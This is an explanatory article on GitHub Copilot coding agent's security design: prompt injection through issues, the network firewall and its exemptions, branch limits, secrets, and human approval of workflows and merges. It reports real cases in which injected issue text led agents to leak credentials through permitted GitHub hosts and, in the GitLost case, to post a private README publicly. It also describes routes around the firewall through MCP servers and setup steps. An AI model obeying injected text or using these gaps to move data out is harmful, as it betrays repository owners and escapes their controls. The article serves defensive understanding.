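# GitHub Copilot coding agent's security model: firewall, branch limits and human approval

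## How the coding agent works and why prompt injection threatens it

GitHub Copilot coding agent is an AI system that takes a written programming task, works on it unattended on GitHub's servers, and returns a proposed change for a person to review. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where software developers store and discuss their code. GitHub (2025) released the agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025, at first to subscribers of two paid plans, and recommended it for tasks of low to medium complexity in code that already has good tests. GitHub has since renamed the product Copilot cloud agent. The new name appears in GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (31 March 2026) and *Copilot cloud agent fields added to usage metrics* (23 April 2026).

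The agent can run commands and change code, and some of the text it works from comes from strangers. Most of its security measures exist because of that combination.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a small open-source project converts recipe measurements. Its files are in a repository, which stores the code and the history of every change. Anyone can read this public repository, but only a few maintainers have write access, meaning permission to change it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A user opens one to report that the program rounds half a teaspoon down to zero.

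A maintainer reads the issue, agrees that it is a bug, and assigns it to Copilot. GitHub then starts a temporary machine on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs. Projects mainly use Actions to run workflows, which are jobs, such as running tests, that start when something happens in the repository. Workflows often need secrets (passwords, keys and tokens that the owners store with GitHub) for tasks such as publishing a new release. The agent runs on the same service but does not get those secrets by default. According to GitHub's *Application card*, a document on the uses and limits of its Copilot agents, the coding agent receives only the secrets that owners add to a separate environment set up for it.

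The agent is a large language model plus software that carries out the actions the model outputs. The software combines the text of the issue with other relevant context into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software performs the action, adds the result to the prompt, and sends it back to the model for the next action. For the teaspoon bug, the agent might find the rounding function, change it, run the tests, read an error message and try a second fix. Everything the agent reads is added to the same prompt, regardless of who wrote it.

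The agent pushes its changes to a branch, a separate line of the project's history that leaves the main version unchanged. It also opens a draft pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into another, and asks the maintainer to review it. She can request changes by mentioning @copilot in a comment, and the agent resumes work on the same branch. Once she is satisfied, she merges the change herself.

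GitHub limits each task to one repository, one branch at a time, at most one pull request, and 59 minutes per session with no extension, according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub destroys the temporary machine afterwards. Since March 2026, the agent has also been able to work on a branch without opening a pull request if someone starts it from Copilot Chat or the repository's Agents tab. Assigning an issue to the agent still produces a pull request.

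### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Suppose the stranger who reported the teaspoon bug had added a sentence asking any AI that works on the issue to also rename the project "Teapot". The maintainer wanted only a rounding fix. If the agent renames the project anyway, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, because he put text where a model would read it and the model treated it as an instruction.

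The teapot was harmless, but the extra sentence could equally have asked for a password or a private file. If the agent had then put that material somewhere the stranger could read it, that would have been exfiltration, the transfer of code, keys or other private data to someone not entitled to them. In a public repository, where anyone can read the code, the things worth stealing are mostly credentials, but a private repository's code is worth stealing too.

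The model can't reliably tell the maintainer's instructions from text a stranger has added. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never executes the text. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

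As partial remedies, developers train models to give more weight to trusted instructions, mark outside text with special tokens, or run a second program that looks for suspicious phrases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such defences lower the risk but are not a general solution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and does not settle whether it is possible.

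In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further and argue that separation is the wrong goal. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant was already authorised to reply, and the other made an ordinary request. Two classifiers built to detect injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the user had asked only for a summary, a model trained to resist injections still replied to 88.2% of the emails that made the false claim, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from. In a separate test, an automated attacker that varied the context of its requests succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

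An informal impossibility argument underlies these results. For any action a defender wants to block, an attacker can describe circumstances in which the action would be proper. The agent usually cannot check whether the description is true, so it must either accept such claims and let some attacks through or reject them all and refuse legitimate work as well.

The argument also applies to the coding agent, and I expect it to be at least as strong there, but the percentages do not carry over because they come from email assistants.

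An issue is a request, so an agent that ignored every instruction in it could not resolve it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a model cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because legitimate evidence changes its behaviour too.

### Who and what can reach the agent

One of GitHub's two controls on the agent's input restricts whose input reaches it. In *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent*, GitHub states that only users with write access can set the agent to work, and that the agent never sees comments from anyone else. GitHub narrowed the rule for pull requests a few months after launch. Since the change announced in the release notice *Copilot coding agent* (5 August 2025), the agent acts on a pull request comment only if someone with write access mentions @copilot in it, so maintainers can discuss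 the agent's work without triggering it.

This keeps a stranger from starting the agent or joining the conversation once it is under way. But anyone can write an issue on a public repository, and if a maintainer assigns that issue to the agent, the stranger's text becomes the agent's task. GitHub recognises the ambiguity and has asked whether the directive then comes from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it.

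GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced automations, which run the agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue or opens or updates a pull request. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added comments as a trigger in August. No maintainer reads the issue, pull request or comment first. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, automations ignore events from people without write access by default, but a user can choose to allow them. GitHub's June 2026 documentation offered automations only in private and internal repositories, where a complete stranger cannot open an issue but someone with read-only access might be able to.

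The other control is a filter that removes hidden characters from an issue or comment before the agent receives it. GitHub displays issues as formatted pages, which do not show everything an author types. An agent that receives the raw text gets all of it, so, as *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out, the maintainer and the agent can be looking at different documents. That undermines the maintainer's click, since she cannot vouch for text she never saw. GitHub gives HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display, as an example of what the filter removes.

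Researchers have nevertheless twice got hidden text past maintainers and into the agent. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 (*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*). The security engineer Aonan Guan and two colleagues reported it again in April 2026, in findings that SecurityWeek covered in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. According to GitHub's documentation, the hidden text in the 2026 report should never have reached the agent. GitHub confirmed the finding and classified it as a known architectural limitation. The two demonstrations don't show how often the filter fails, but they do show that it isn't a guarantee. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* more carefully states that filtering reduces the chance of hidden harmful instructions.

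Even a perfect filter for hidden text would not remove visible instructions. A maintainer with forty open issues may skim a long one, and an injection phrased as a plausible technical requirement may not look odd to her.

### GitHub's principles and the three safeguards

In November 2025 GitHub (2025) published the rules behind its hosted agents, in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*. It named three risks: exfiltration, prompt injection, and confusion over who is responsible for what an agent does. Its six rules are:

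1. Make all the context that guides the agent visible to the user.
2. Put the agent behind a firewall.
3. Limit its access to sensitive information.
4. Allow no irreversible change without a person's involvement.
5. Attribute each action both to the agent and to the person who started it.
6. Gather context only from authorised users.

The first and last rules govern what the agent takes in, and they are the ones an assigned issue makes hard to enforce. GitHub writes that it will "attempt to remove" hidden text, then, a sentence later, that the agent receives only what maintainers can clearly see. The demonstrations support the first, weaker claim. GitHub bases what the agent may do on the permissions of the user who starts it. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges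 should drop to that person's. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's issue could change nothing in the repository. This would be safe, but it would also make the product useless for much of what open-source maintainers want from it.

The second, third and fourth rules do not depend on the model detecting an attack. David C recommends this kind of protection, in which ordinary software constrains what the system can do even after an injection has worked. GitHub has three main safeguards of this kind for the coding agent. A firewall limits the internet addresses that the agent's commands can reach to those on an allowlist. A branch limit gives the agent write access to a single branch, either that of an existing pull request where someone has mentioned @copilot or a new one whose name begins with copilot/. Workflow approval, by default, prevents the project's workflows from running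 on the agent's code until a person with write access clicks to allow them. This step is separate from the review before merge.

Other Copilot products have also had flaws. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (TechRepublic) describes one in Copilot Chat, and *RoguePilot flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one in Codespaces, GitHub's hosted workspaces for developers. Chat, Codespaces, the VS Code extension and Copilot CLI all run outside these three safeguards, so their flaws don't show how well the safeguards work.

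## The firewall: what it blocks and what it leaves open

The coding agent needs internet access for ordinary work, often to download packages (code published by other people) before it can run a project's tests. But the same connection can carry private data out. *Customizing or disabling the firewall for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub's main documentation page on the subject, presents the firewall as a way to manage this risk, known as exfiltration, whether the cause is a malicious instruction or unexpected behaviour by the model. The firewall works the same way in both cases because it checks only where a request is going.

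### From a command to a warning

Suppose the agent has changed the rounding function in the recipe converter and needs a Python package to run the tests. Its install command sends a request to `pypi.org`, the main public registry for Python packages. The firewall allows the request because that address is on the allowlist.

If one of the tests looks up ingredient weights on a food website that isn't on the allowlist, the firewall blocks the request. Copilot then adds a warning that gives the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning goes into the description of a new pull request, or into a comment if the agent is working on an existing one.

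Many of these warnings will be as harmless as this one, and the maintainer can resolve them by adding the site to the allowlist. If a warning shows an unfamiliar address and a command unrelated to rounding, the maintainer has good reason to reread the issue for an injection. The firewall warns only about blocked requests, so if the agent sends something to a permitted address, the pull request won't contain a firewall warning about it.

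### Three sets of permitted addresses

The first set consists of the hosts (named machines or services on the internet) that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. The firewall always allows these, and GitHub offers no setting to block them. The agent needs them to fetch the repository's code and send its changes back.

GitHub chose the second set, the recommended allowlist, mainly so that the agent can download what a project depends on. It is on by default and covers:

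- package repositories for common operating systems, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat
- package registries for twelve programming languages, including Python, JavaScript, Java and Rust
- container registries such as Docker Hub, which distribute programs bundled with everything they need to run
- certificate authorities, which the machine contacts to check that a website's security certificate is valid
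- download sites for the web browsers that Playwright, a tool for testing web pages, controls.

The complete list in GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, has more than 200 entries. Some fall outside those five categories, including hosts that serve content from GitHub itself, storage for files that workflows produce, and the download sites of HashiCorp, which makes server management software. Most entries allow access to a whole host, but a few are narrower. On Google's general storage service, where any customer can keep files, GitHub permits only specific folders, such as the one that holds packages for the programming language Dart.

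Administrators write the third set themselves. For example, if a company keeps its own packages on an internal registry, the agent cannot download them until someone adds that registry as a custom entry.

### How a custom entry matches a request

An administrator can enter either a domain, such as `packages.contoso.corp`, or a URL, which adds a protocol before the domain and a path after it.

A domain rule allows traffic to that domain and its subdomains. A URL rule is stricter, allowing traffic only if the protocol and host match exactly and the path is the one in the rule or beneath it.

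| Request | Domain rule: `packages.contoso.corp` | URL rule: `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/tags/latest` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-2` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `ftp://packages.contoso.corp` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `https://prod.packages.contoso.corp` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `https://artifacts.contoso.corp` | Blocked | Blocked |

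Six of these ten results come from GitHub's examples, and the other four follow from the wording of the rules. A domain rule sets no condition on path or protocol, so it should allow the first three requests. A URL rule specifies one exact host, so it should block the `prod` request.

Neither rule covers `artifacts.contoso.corp` in the last row, even though it belongs to the same company, because it is a sibling of `packages.contoso.corp` and not a subdomain of it. An administrator could enter `contoso.corp` to avoid adding such hosts one at a time, but that would make all of them possible destinations for an agent compromised by prompt injection. A URL rule is safer for a host where many people can store files, and GitHub follows this pattern for Google's storage service.

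### What the firewall does not cover

GitHub documents three limits on the firewall. The most important is that it applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which passes the model's commands to Bash, a program that runs them. Two other kinds of process can run alongside the agent without going through that tool, so the firewall does not cover them.

The firewall does not check network requests made by MCP servers. These programs give the agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A team might connect one that searches its internal documents or reads its error reports. If the server can post messages or open any web page, an agent compromised by prompt injection can try to send data out through it, however short the allowlist is. An administrator who connects an MCP server therefore has to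 check what it can reach.

The other exemption is for setup steps, the commands that a repository's owners configure to prepare the machine before the agent starts. This exemption is easier to defend because the owners write the commands, so a stranger who can only file an issue has no direct way to change them. But the commands may install a malicious package. When GitHub (2026) announced its separate GitHub package firewall in October, it said that a growing number of malware attacks steal credentials during package installation, before anyone has run the package's code. If the setup steps install such a package, the agent's firewall will not stop it from connecting to its makers.

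The package firewall addresses that problem by checking what comes in. It sits between a machine and the package registries and inspects requests and downloads for signs of malicious activity. Administrators can have it check packages against GitHub's database of known malware and vulnerabilities, or impose a cooldown period. It is in public preview for GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers and protects a coding agent only if someone configures the agent's machine to use it. GitHub lists only checks on packages, which would do little to stop an agent from sending private data to a permitted site.

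The machines GitHub provides for Actions allow unrestricted outbound access to the internet, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged in *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap*, published in March. The agent's firewall adds restrictions to this open network, so a process that escapes the firewall can connect freely to the internet.

The second documented limit is that the firewall works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, so it does not filter the traffic of an MCP server that another company runs on its own machines. Once data reaches that server, the company's software determines where it goes next.

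The third limit GitHub lists is that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and exfiltrate data. GitHub says the firewall protects in common scenarios but "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". On that basis, an owner should not rely on the firewall to protect a valuable password given to the agent.

### Who controls the settings

At first, administrators configured the firewall through Actions variables, named values that workflows can read. In July 2025, about two months after the agent's launch, GitHub moved the controls to a settings page in each repository. Administrators could now add custom hosts, opt out of the recommended allowlist or switch the firewall off.

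Opting out of the recommended list makes the firewall stricter, and GitHub called this "a more locked-down configuration" in its July notice. In an older version of its documentation, however, GitHub warned that turning the list off would probably increase the risk of unauthorised access to external resources. That looks like a mistake, because removing permitted addresses cannot give the agent more places to send data. The warning no longer appears in the August 2026 version.

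Opting out stops the agent from downloading packages from the usual registries. Because setup steps are exempt from the firewall, owners can still install everything the project needs before the agent starts, using commands they chose themselves, and then let it work with a very short allowlist. This suits projects whose dependencies rarely change better than those where the agent often has to add or upgrade packages.

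Until April 2026, administrators had to make these choices separately for each repository. That month, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced central control for organisations, which are shared accounts that own many repositories. An organisation's owners can now turn the firewall or the recommended list on or off for all repositories, add custom entries that apply to every repository, and decide whether repository administrators may add their own. GitHub combines the two levels of custom entries, and repository administrators cannot delete entries added by the organisation.

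The firewall and the recommended list are both on by default, but the organisation's setting for each is "Let repositories decide", and repository administrators may add custom entries. Unless an organisation's owners change the firewall setting, any repository administrator can still turn the firewall off, which lets the agent connect to any host.

Organisation owners have to change two settings to set a minimum level of protection that repository administrators can't weaken. The first forces the firewall on, so administrators can't disable it. They can still add broad custom domains, which may weaken the firewall nearly as much, so owners also have to forbid custom entries at the repository level. Someone central then has to handle every request for a new address. A large company may find that worth the trouble for repositories that hold sensitive code, but the documented setting is organisation-wide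 and would apply to every other repository too.

In July 2026, GitHub extended the same kind of protection to Copilot code review, a separate tool that comments on pull requests. According to GitHub's notice (2026), code review now runs behind its own firewall by default, and administrators configure it separately from the coding agent's. A team can therefore let the coding agent download packages while giving code review, which may need less access, a shorter allowlist.

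The July release left out self-hosted runners, the machines of their own on which some organisations run Actions jobs. These runners do not support the firewall, but GitHub still allows code review to run on them without it. Organisations that use self-hosted runners therefore need their own network controls.

The same release made code review read a project's custom instructions from the branch proposed for merging instead of the branch that would receive the changes. Teams can now test new instructions before adopting them, but anyone who can write to the proposed branch can also influence the reviewer, which makes a firewall around the reviewer more useful.

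### Exfiltration through a permitted destination

Even at its strictest settings, the firewall has to allow traffic to GitHub's own hosts. Guan and his colleagues reported in April 2026 that the agent exposed four credentials after someone assigned it an issue containing an injection. The firewall did not stop the credentials from leaving because they went out through GitHub.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* lists three protections that failed: the firewall, a filter meant to keep sensitive values away from the agent's commands, and a scanner that looks for secrets in the agent's output. The scanner examines content, which the firewall cannot do, but it did not recognise the credentials. Checking content as well as destinations is sensible, though a scanner catches only what it can recognise, and an attacker has some control over what the secrets look like.

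GitHub first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. It later reopened the report and paid the researchers a $500 bounty in March. Sources differ on when GitHub described the flaw as a known architectural limitation. SecurityWeek connects that description with the later decision, along with GitHub's remark that the work had "sparked some great internal discussions", while Techzine places nearly the same description in GitHub's initial reply. In both accounts, GitHub treated the problem as a consequence of the design, which is a fair description of the firewall's part in it.

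GitHub published no advisory and did not assign a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. The Next Web objects that without these, people who run old versions of a tool may never learn they are exposed. This concern applies more to the Anthropic and Google tools that Guan also tested, because GitHub runs the coding agent on its own servers and can update it for everyone. An advisory would still have helped repository owners, who could have reconsidered which credentials to give the agent and which issues to assign to it.

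The underlying weakness is common to all allowlists of this kind, which filter requests by destination and cannot judge what they carry. An allowlist that lets the agent send a bug fix to GitHub also lets it send a stolen password there. If the repository is public, the attacker can then read the password. Trail of Bits also used a permitted host in its August 2025 demonstration, so two separate teams have got around the firewall without having to break it.

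The firewall still makes it harder to steal code. Without it, an injected agent could send a private repository's code straight to a server the attacker owns. With the firewall on, the attacker needs a permitted service from which he can collect the code, or a process that the firewall does not cover. Some attackers will fail at that, and an attempt to reach an unlisted server produces a warning that a maintainer may notice. The protection is weakest for public repositories, because GitHub is the one destination that nobody can block and the attacker can read what the agent posts there.

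### Planned changes

GitHub did not change its description of the firewall's limits after Guan's report. Its August 2026 documentation lists the same three limits as the older version, which predates organisation-wide control.

GitHub's March roadmap includes a second, stronger firewall for the machines it provides for Actions. It would run outside the machine, so that even an attacker with complete control of the machine could not alter it. GitHub makes no such promise about the agent's current firewall. Organisations could first use the new firewall only to record each request and the command that caused it, then start blocking once they knew which addresses their jobs needed. GitHub aimed for a public preview within six to nine months, between late September and late December 2026. The roadmap does not explain how the new firewall would work with the agent's existing one.

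Its rules could also be more precise. An organisation could specify which HTTP methods (types of web request) to permit, as well as which destinations. A rule could then let the agent download from a package registry but not upload to it. That would close some routes through permitted hosts, but not the one in Guan's report, because the agent has to write to GitHub to deliver its work.

The agent's environment is also due to change. In *Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing*, GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge the coding agent and Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app into a single product, no earlier than 28 September. The agent would then use a system called Sandbox, which GitHub said would make it faster. GitHub did not say in the announcement whether the move would change the firewall or the list of processes it covers.

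## Branch limits and the agent's credentials

The coding agent has to write to GitHub to deliver its work, so GitHub restricts where in a repository the agent can write. A project's main version usually sits on its default branch, often named `main`. If a prompt injection makes the agent put harmful code on another branch, the maintainer can delete that branch and `main` is unaffected.

### From a naming rule to one branch per task

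At launch, the agent could push (upload changes) only to branches whose names began with `copilot/`, according to GitHub's documentation from June 2025. People rarely name their own branches that way, so the rule protected nearly all the branches people worked on from the agent's pushes.

By April 2026, GitHub's page on the agent's risks included the current rule, which limits the agent to one branch per task. This is a new copilot/ branch or, if the agent was called by an @copilot mention on an existing pull request, that pull request's branch, whatever its name.

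The new rule is tighter in one way, because the 2025 rule, as written, covered every copilot/ branch, including those made for other tasks. But the new rule also lets a comment open a person's own branch to the agent, which matters more. Suppose a developer on the recipe converter has spent a week on a branch named `metric-units`. A colleague can now ask @copilot to fix a failing test there, and the agent adds its commits (saved sets of changes) on top of hers. This is convenient, but a bad commit can end up in the middle of her good work, where a reviewer may miss it, and deleting the whole branch to remove it would discard her work too.

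Some projects keep a permanent branch, such as `develop`, and regularly open pull requests from it into `main`. Under the 2026 wording, mentioning @copilot on one of those pull requests would give the agent write access to `develop`.

GitHub's guide for enterprise owners, as of November 2026, says that the agent cannot push to a default branch. GitHub's application card infers the same limit from the one-branch rule, but that rule is not quite enough to establish it, because a project can open a pull request from `main` into a release branch. The guide does not repeat the one-branch rule, but it refers readers to the page on risks.

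### Pushes, tokens and repository access

A developer with write access can normally run any command in Git, the program that records a project's history, including commands that delete branches or overwrite their history. GitHub says the agent can perform only "simple push operations" and cannot run `git push` itself. GitHub does not define "simple", but the word presumably excludes deleting branches and rewriting history. According to Microsoft's training page, the agent's sandbox has read-only access to the repository. These descriptions suggest that separate GitHub software pushes on the agent's behalf, and that a command the model runs on that temporary machine can't change the repository directly.

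The agent authenticates to GitHub with a token. By default, GitHub limits this token to the repository where the agent is running. Guan's report showed that credentials can leave the agent's machine, but a stolen token with the default scope should not give access to the organisation's other private repositories.

The agent can read everything in its repository. Administrators can use content exclusion to tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but GitHub warns that the coding agent does not follow these settings and can see and change the files. A team that wants to keep a file from the agent has to store it elsewhere. Administrators can also let the agent read other repositories through its MCP settings, but it can still make changes only in its own.

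The setup steps use a different token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and developers can set its permissions in the file that defines the steps. GitHub advises granting it as few permissions as possible. This matters because setup steps also run outside the firewall. A malicious package that ran during setup might be able to use a token with write access, and the agent's branch limit would not apply to that token.

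### Rules that owners add

Owners can set their own conditions for changing a branch, using branch protections or a newer system, rulesets. They commonly require that another person approve each change and that certain checks, such as tests, pass before a merge. These rules apply to the agent as they do to human developers.

Some rules are incompatible with the agent. For example, a rule that accepts commits only from listed authors may block the agent from creating or updating pull requests. If the rule is part of a ruleset, administrators can add Copilot to the ruleset's bypass list. This exempts the agent from every rule in that ruleset, so it is safer to put the incompatible rule in a ruleset of its own.

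GitHub also recommends requiring a named team's approval for changes to the files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. Without that rule, a hurried reviewer might merge a change that an agent compromised by prompt injection had proposed to its own instructions. The injection would then affect later tasks too.

### Secrets the agent can use

The agent sometimes needs a password or key, for instance to download packages from a company's private registry. GitHub keeps these in a separate category called Agents secrets. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the agent cannot read the secrets that owners store for Actions workflows, Codespaces or Dependabot, GitHub's automatic dependency updater.

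GitHub passes most Agents secrets to the agent as environment variables, named values that any program on the machine can read. It reserves secrets whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_` for MCP servers. GitHub also masks secret values from people who read the session logs, but an agent compromised by prompt injection can still use the values or try to send them elsewhere.

Owners once had to add these secrets to each repository separately. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* announced that organisations could share one secret across any or all of their repositories. This saves work, but an injection in even the least important of those repositories could expose a key that all of them use. Such a key may also stay valid until someone replaces it. Owners can limit the damage by sharing a secret only with selected repositories and choosing keys with few permissions,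 such as one that can download packages but not publish them.

### One task in a repository with a protected main branch

Suppose the recipe converter belongs to an organisation that also has a private repository, `recipe-server`. The owners have protected `main`, so every change has to arrive through a pull request that another person has approved. They have stored the key for publishing releases as an Actions secret. A maintainer assigns the teaspoon bug to the agent, and GitHub creates a branch named `copilot/fix-rounding`. GitHub's documented rules give these results:

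| What the agent attempts | Result | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the converter's code | Succeeds | Its token covers this repository |
| Push a fix to `copilot/fix-rounding` | Succeeds | This is the task's branch |
| Open a draft pull request into `main` | Succeeds | Each task allows one |
| Push the fix straight to `main` | Refused | The branch limit and the owners' protection both forbid it |
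| Push to `metric-units` | Refused | It is not this task's branch |
| Read `recipe-server` | Refused | The token does not cover it, unless an administrator has widened access |
| Read the publishing key | Refused | The agent receives only Agents secrets |
| Merge its own pull request | Refused | A person has to do that |

The refusals should hold even if the issue contains an injection.

If a colleague later mentions @copilot on the pull request for `metric-units`, the agent starts a new task. It can then push to `metric-units` but not to `copilot/fix-rounding`.

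### Tracing a change afterwards

Each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit has also included a permanent link to the logs of the session that produced it (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). A maintainer who finds a strange change months later can use the link to see what the agent was doing when it made the change.

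Git on its own records whatever author name it receives, so anyone who can push a commit can put Copilot's name on it. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now adds a cryptographic signature to each commit. GitHub marks these commits "Verified" to show that they came from the agent and that nobody has altered them since. Signing also lets the agent work in repositories that require signatures, whose owners previously had to drop the requirement or do without the agent.

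These records help people investigate a bad change, but they do not prevent one. If an injection leads the agent to write harmful code, the commit still gets the "Verified" label because the agent did write it, but the label does not show that anyone has checked the code. The co-author line can also mislead, because it names the maintainer who assigned the issue, not the stranger who wrote the injected text. An investigator would have to go back to the issue and the logs to find the stranger.

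### Why a branch gets more trust than a fork

Outsiders cannot push to a project's repository, so they work on a fork (a copy under their own account) and open a pull request from there. When an outsider's pull request starts a workflow, GitHub normally gives the workflow a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. The coding agent works on a branch inside the repository, where workflows may have access to secrets and permission to change the repository.

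This gives the agent an indirect route to secrets it cannot read itself. A workflow that tests the teaspoon fix runs code the agent wrote. If that workflow also has the publishing key, the agent's code may be able to reach it. GitHub warns on its settings page that unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access or reach Actions secrets if administrators let workflows run without approval. The branch limit doesn't prevent this, so GitHub requires workflow approval by default.

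GitHub treats Dependabot more strictly. Dependabot opens pull requests that update a project's packages to newer versions, any of which could be malicious. To keep compromised packages from capturing secrets, GitHub (2021) has treated workflows that Dependabot starts as if they came from a fork since 1 March 2021, in both public and private repositories. These workflows get a read-only token and only the secrets that owners have set aside for Dependabot, although owners can grant more. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* adds that a workflow keeps its original privileges when a person reruns it, even if that person has greater ones.

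The same reasoning seems to apply to the coding agent, which can also add packages and may be following a stranger's instructions when it does. The practical argument for trusting it more is that fork-style limits break any workflow that has to write to the repository and any test that needs a password. The agent may need a program's full set of tests because it can work on any part of the code, whereas Dependabot mostly changes version numbers.

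GitHub may have experimented with withholding Actions secrets from workflows triggered by the agent. In a forum thread from late 2025, *Workflows triggered by github-copilot-agent no longer have access to secrets*, a user showed that the same workflow had received Actions secrets on an earlier agent pull request but none on a later one. Another user had noticed the same change, and a third called it intentional, without linking to an announcement. Yet GitHub's settings page still warns that Actions secrets may be accessible, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) says that workflows may have access to secrets depending on the configuration. Owners should assume that workflows have this access. They can check their own repository in the setup log of a workflow run, which shows where its secrets came from.

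The branch limit also does not restrict who can read the agent's work. In a public repository, anyone can read a copilot/ branch as soon as the agent pushes to it, before a maintainer has looked at it. If the agent has included a password, deleting the branch will not remove copies others have already made.

### GitLost and access across an organisation

A flaw in another GitHub product shows why the limit to one repository matters. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets teams describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report for the company Noma Security, describes a test of one such workflow. The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue, and it could post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

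An outsider put a prompt injection in an issue on a public repository. The agent fetched the README from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The outsider needed no access to the organisation beyond the ability to open an issue.

According to GitHub's documentation, Agentic Workflows can read other repositories only if someone supplies an additional token. The leak therefore depended on a choice by whoever configured the workflow, as well as on the model's failure to resist the injection.

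If the agent had had access only to the public repository, it could still have followed the injected instructions and posted a comment, but it could not have fetched the private README. A branch limit would not have prevented the leak, because the agent posted the file in a comment and pushed nothing. Copilot coding agent has this narrower access by default, but an administrator who lets it read more repositories through MCP settings removes the protection that would have stopped this leak.

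## Human approval before workflows run and before code is merged

The branch limit keeps the agent's code off `main`, but the code can still do harm if the project's workflows (its tests and other automated jobs) run it before anyone merges it. GitHub therefore asks people to approve the workflows before they run on the agent's pull requests, and separately to review the code before merging it. A maintainer can approve the workflows and still reject the code, for instance because a test failed.

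### Why tests need permission to run

When the agent opens a pull request or pushes changes to one, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project and doesn't run workflows until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows".

Suppose the recipe converter's test workflow also publishes a trial version of the program, so it has the publishing key. If a prompt injection makes the agent write code that steals keys, the workflow runs that code along with the teaspoon fix. The maintainer can close the pull request a minute later, leaving `main` unchanged, but the attacker may already have the key and be able to publish a release in the project's name.

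Of the three safeguards, only workflow approval could stop this, because the agent's firewall and branch limit don't apply to the workflow.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells maintainers to inspect the changes before approving a workflow run, and to look especially carefully at changes to workflow files. Those files determine which commands a workflow runs and which secrets it uses, so one changed line there can matter more than a hundred elsewhere. But maintainers can approve the run without reading the changes.

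### The setting that skips workflow approval

On 13 March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that lets workflows run on the agent's code without approval. GitHub explained that requiring approval delays the test results for the agent's work. If the agent finishes at midnight, its workflows wait until a maintainer approves them in the morning. If a test then fails, the workflows for the agent's next attempt need approval again.

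Approval remains the default, and the setting comes with the warning from GitHub about unreviewed code reaching secrets.

How much time skipping approval saves depends on the project. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the agent already runs the project's tests while it works. It does so without the Actions secrets. The recipe converter's tests need no password, so a workflow that only ran them would mostly repeat what the agent had done. Skipping approval helps more when tests need a password or a special machine, but GitHub's warning matters most for tests that need a password.

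### Who can approve and merge

GitHub does not let the agent mark its draft pull requests ready for review, approve them or merge them.

If the repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count, so the maintainer who assigned the teaspoon bug needs a colleague to approve the fix. Without this rule, a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it themselves, bypassing the requirement for a second person.

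This rule does not ensure an independent review before merge, although Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says it does. If the owners haven't required approvals, the maintainer can merge the fix alone. Even if they have, owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Many small projects also have only one maintainer, who has no colleague to ask for a review.

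The rule also covers only the person who asked the agent to create the pull request. A colleague who mentions @copilot on the existing `metric-units` pull request has requested new code but not a new pull request, so under GitHub's wording he might still be able to approve the result.

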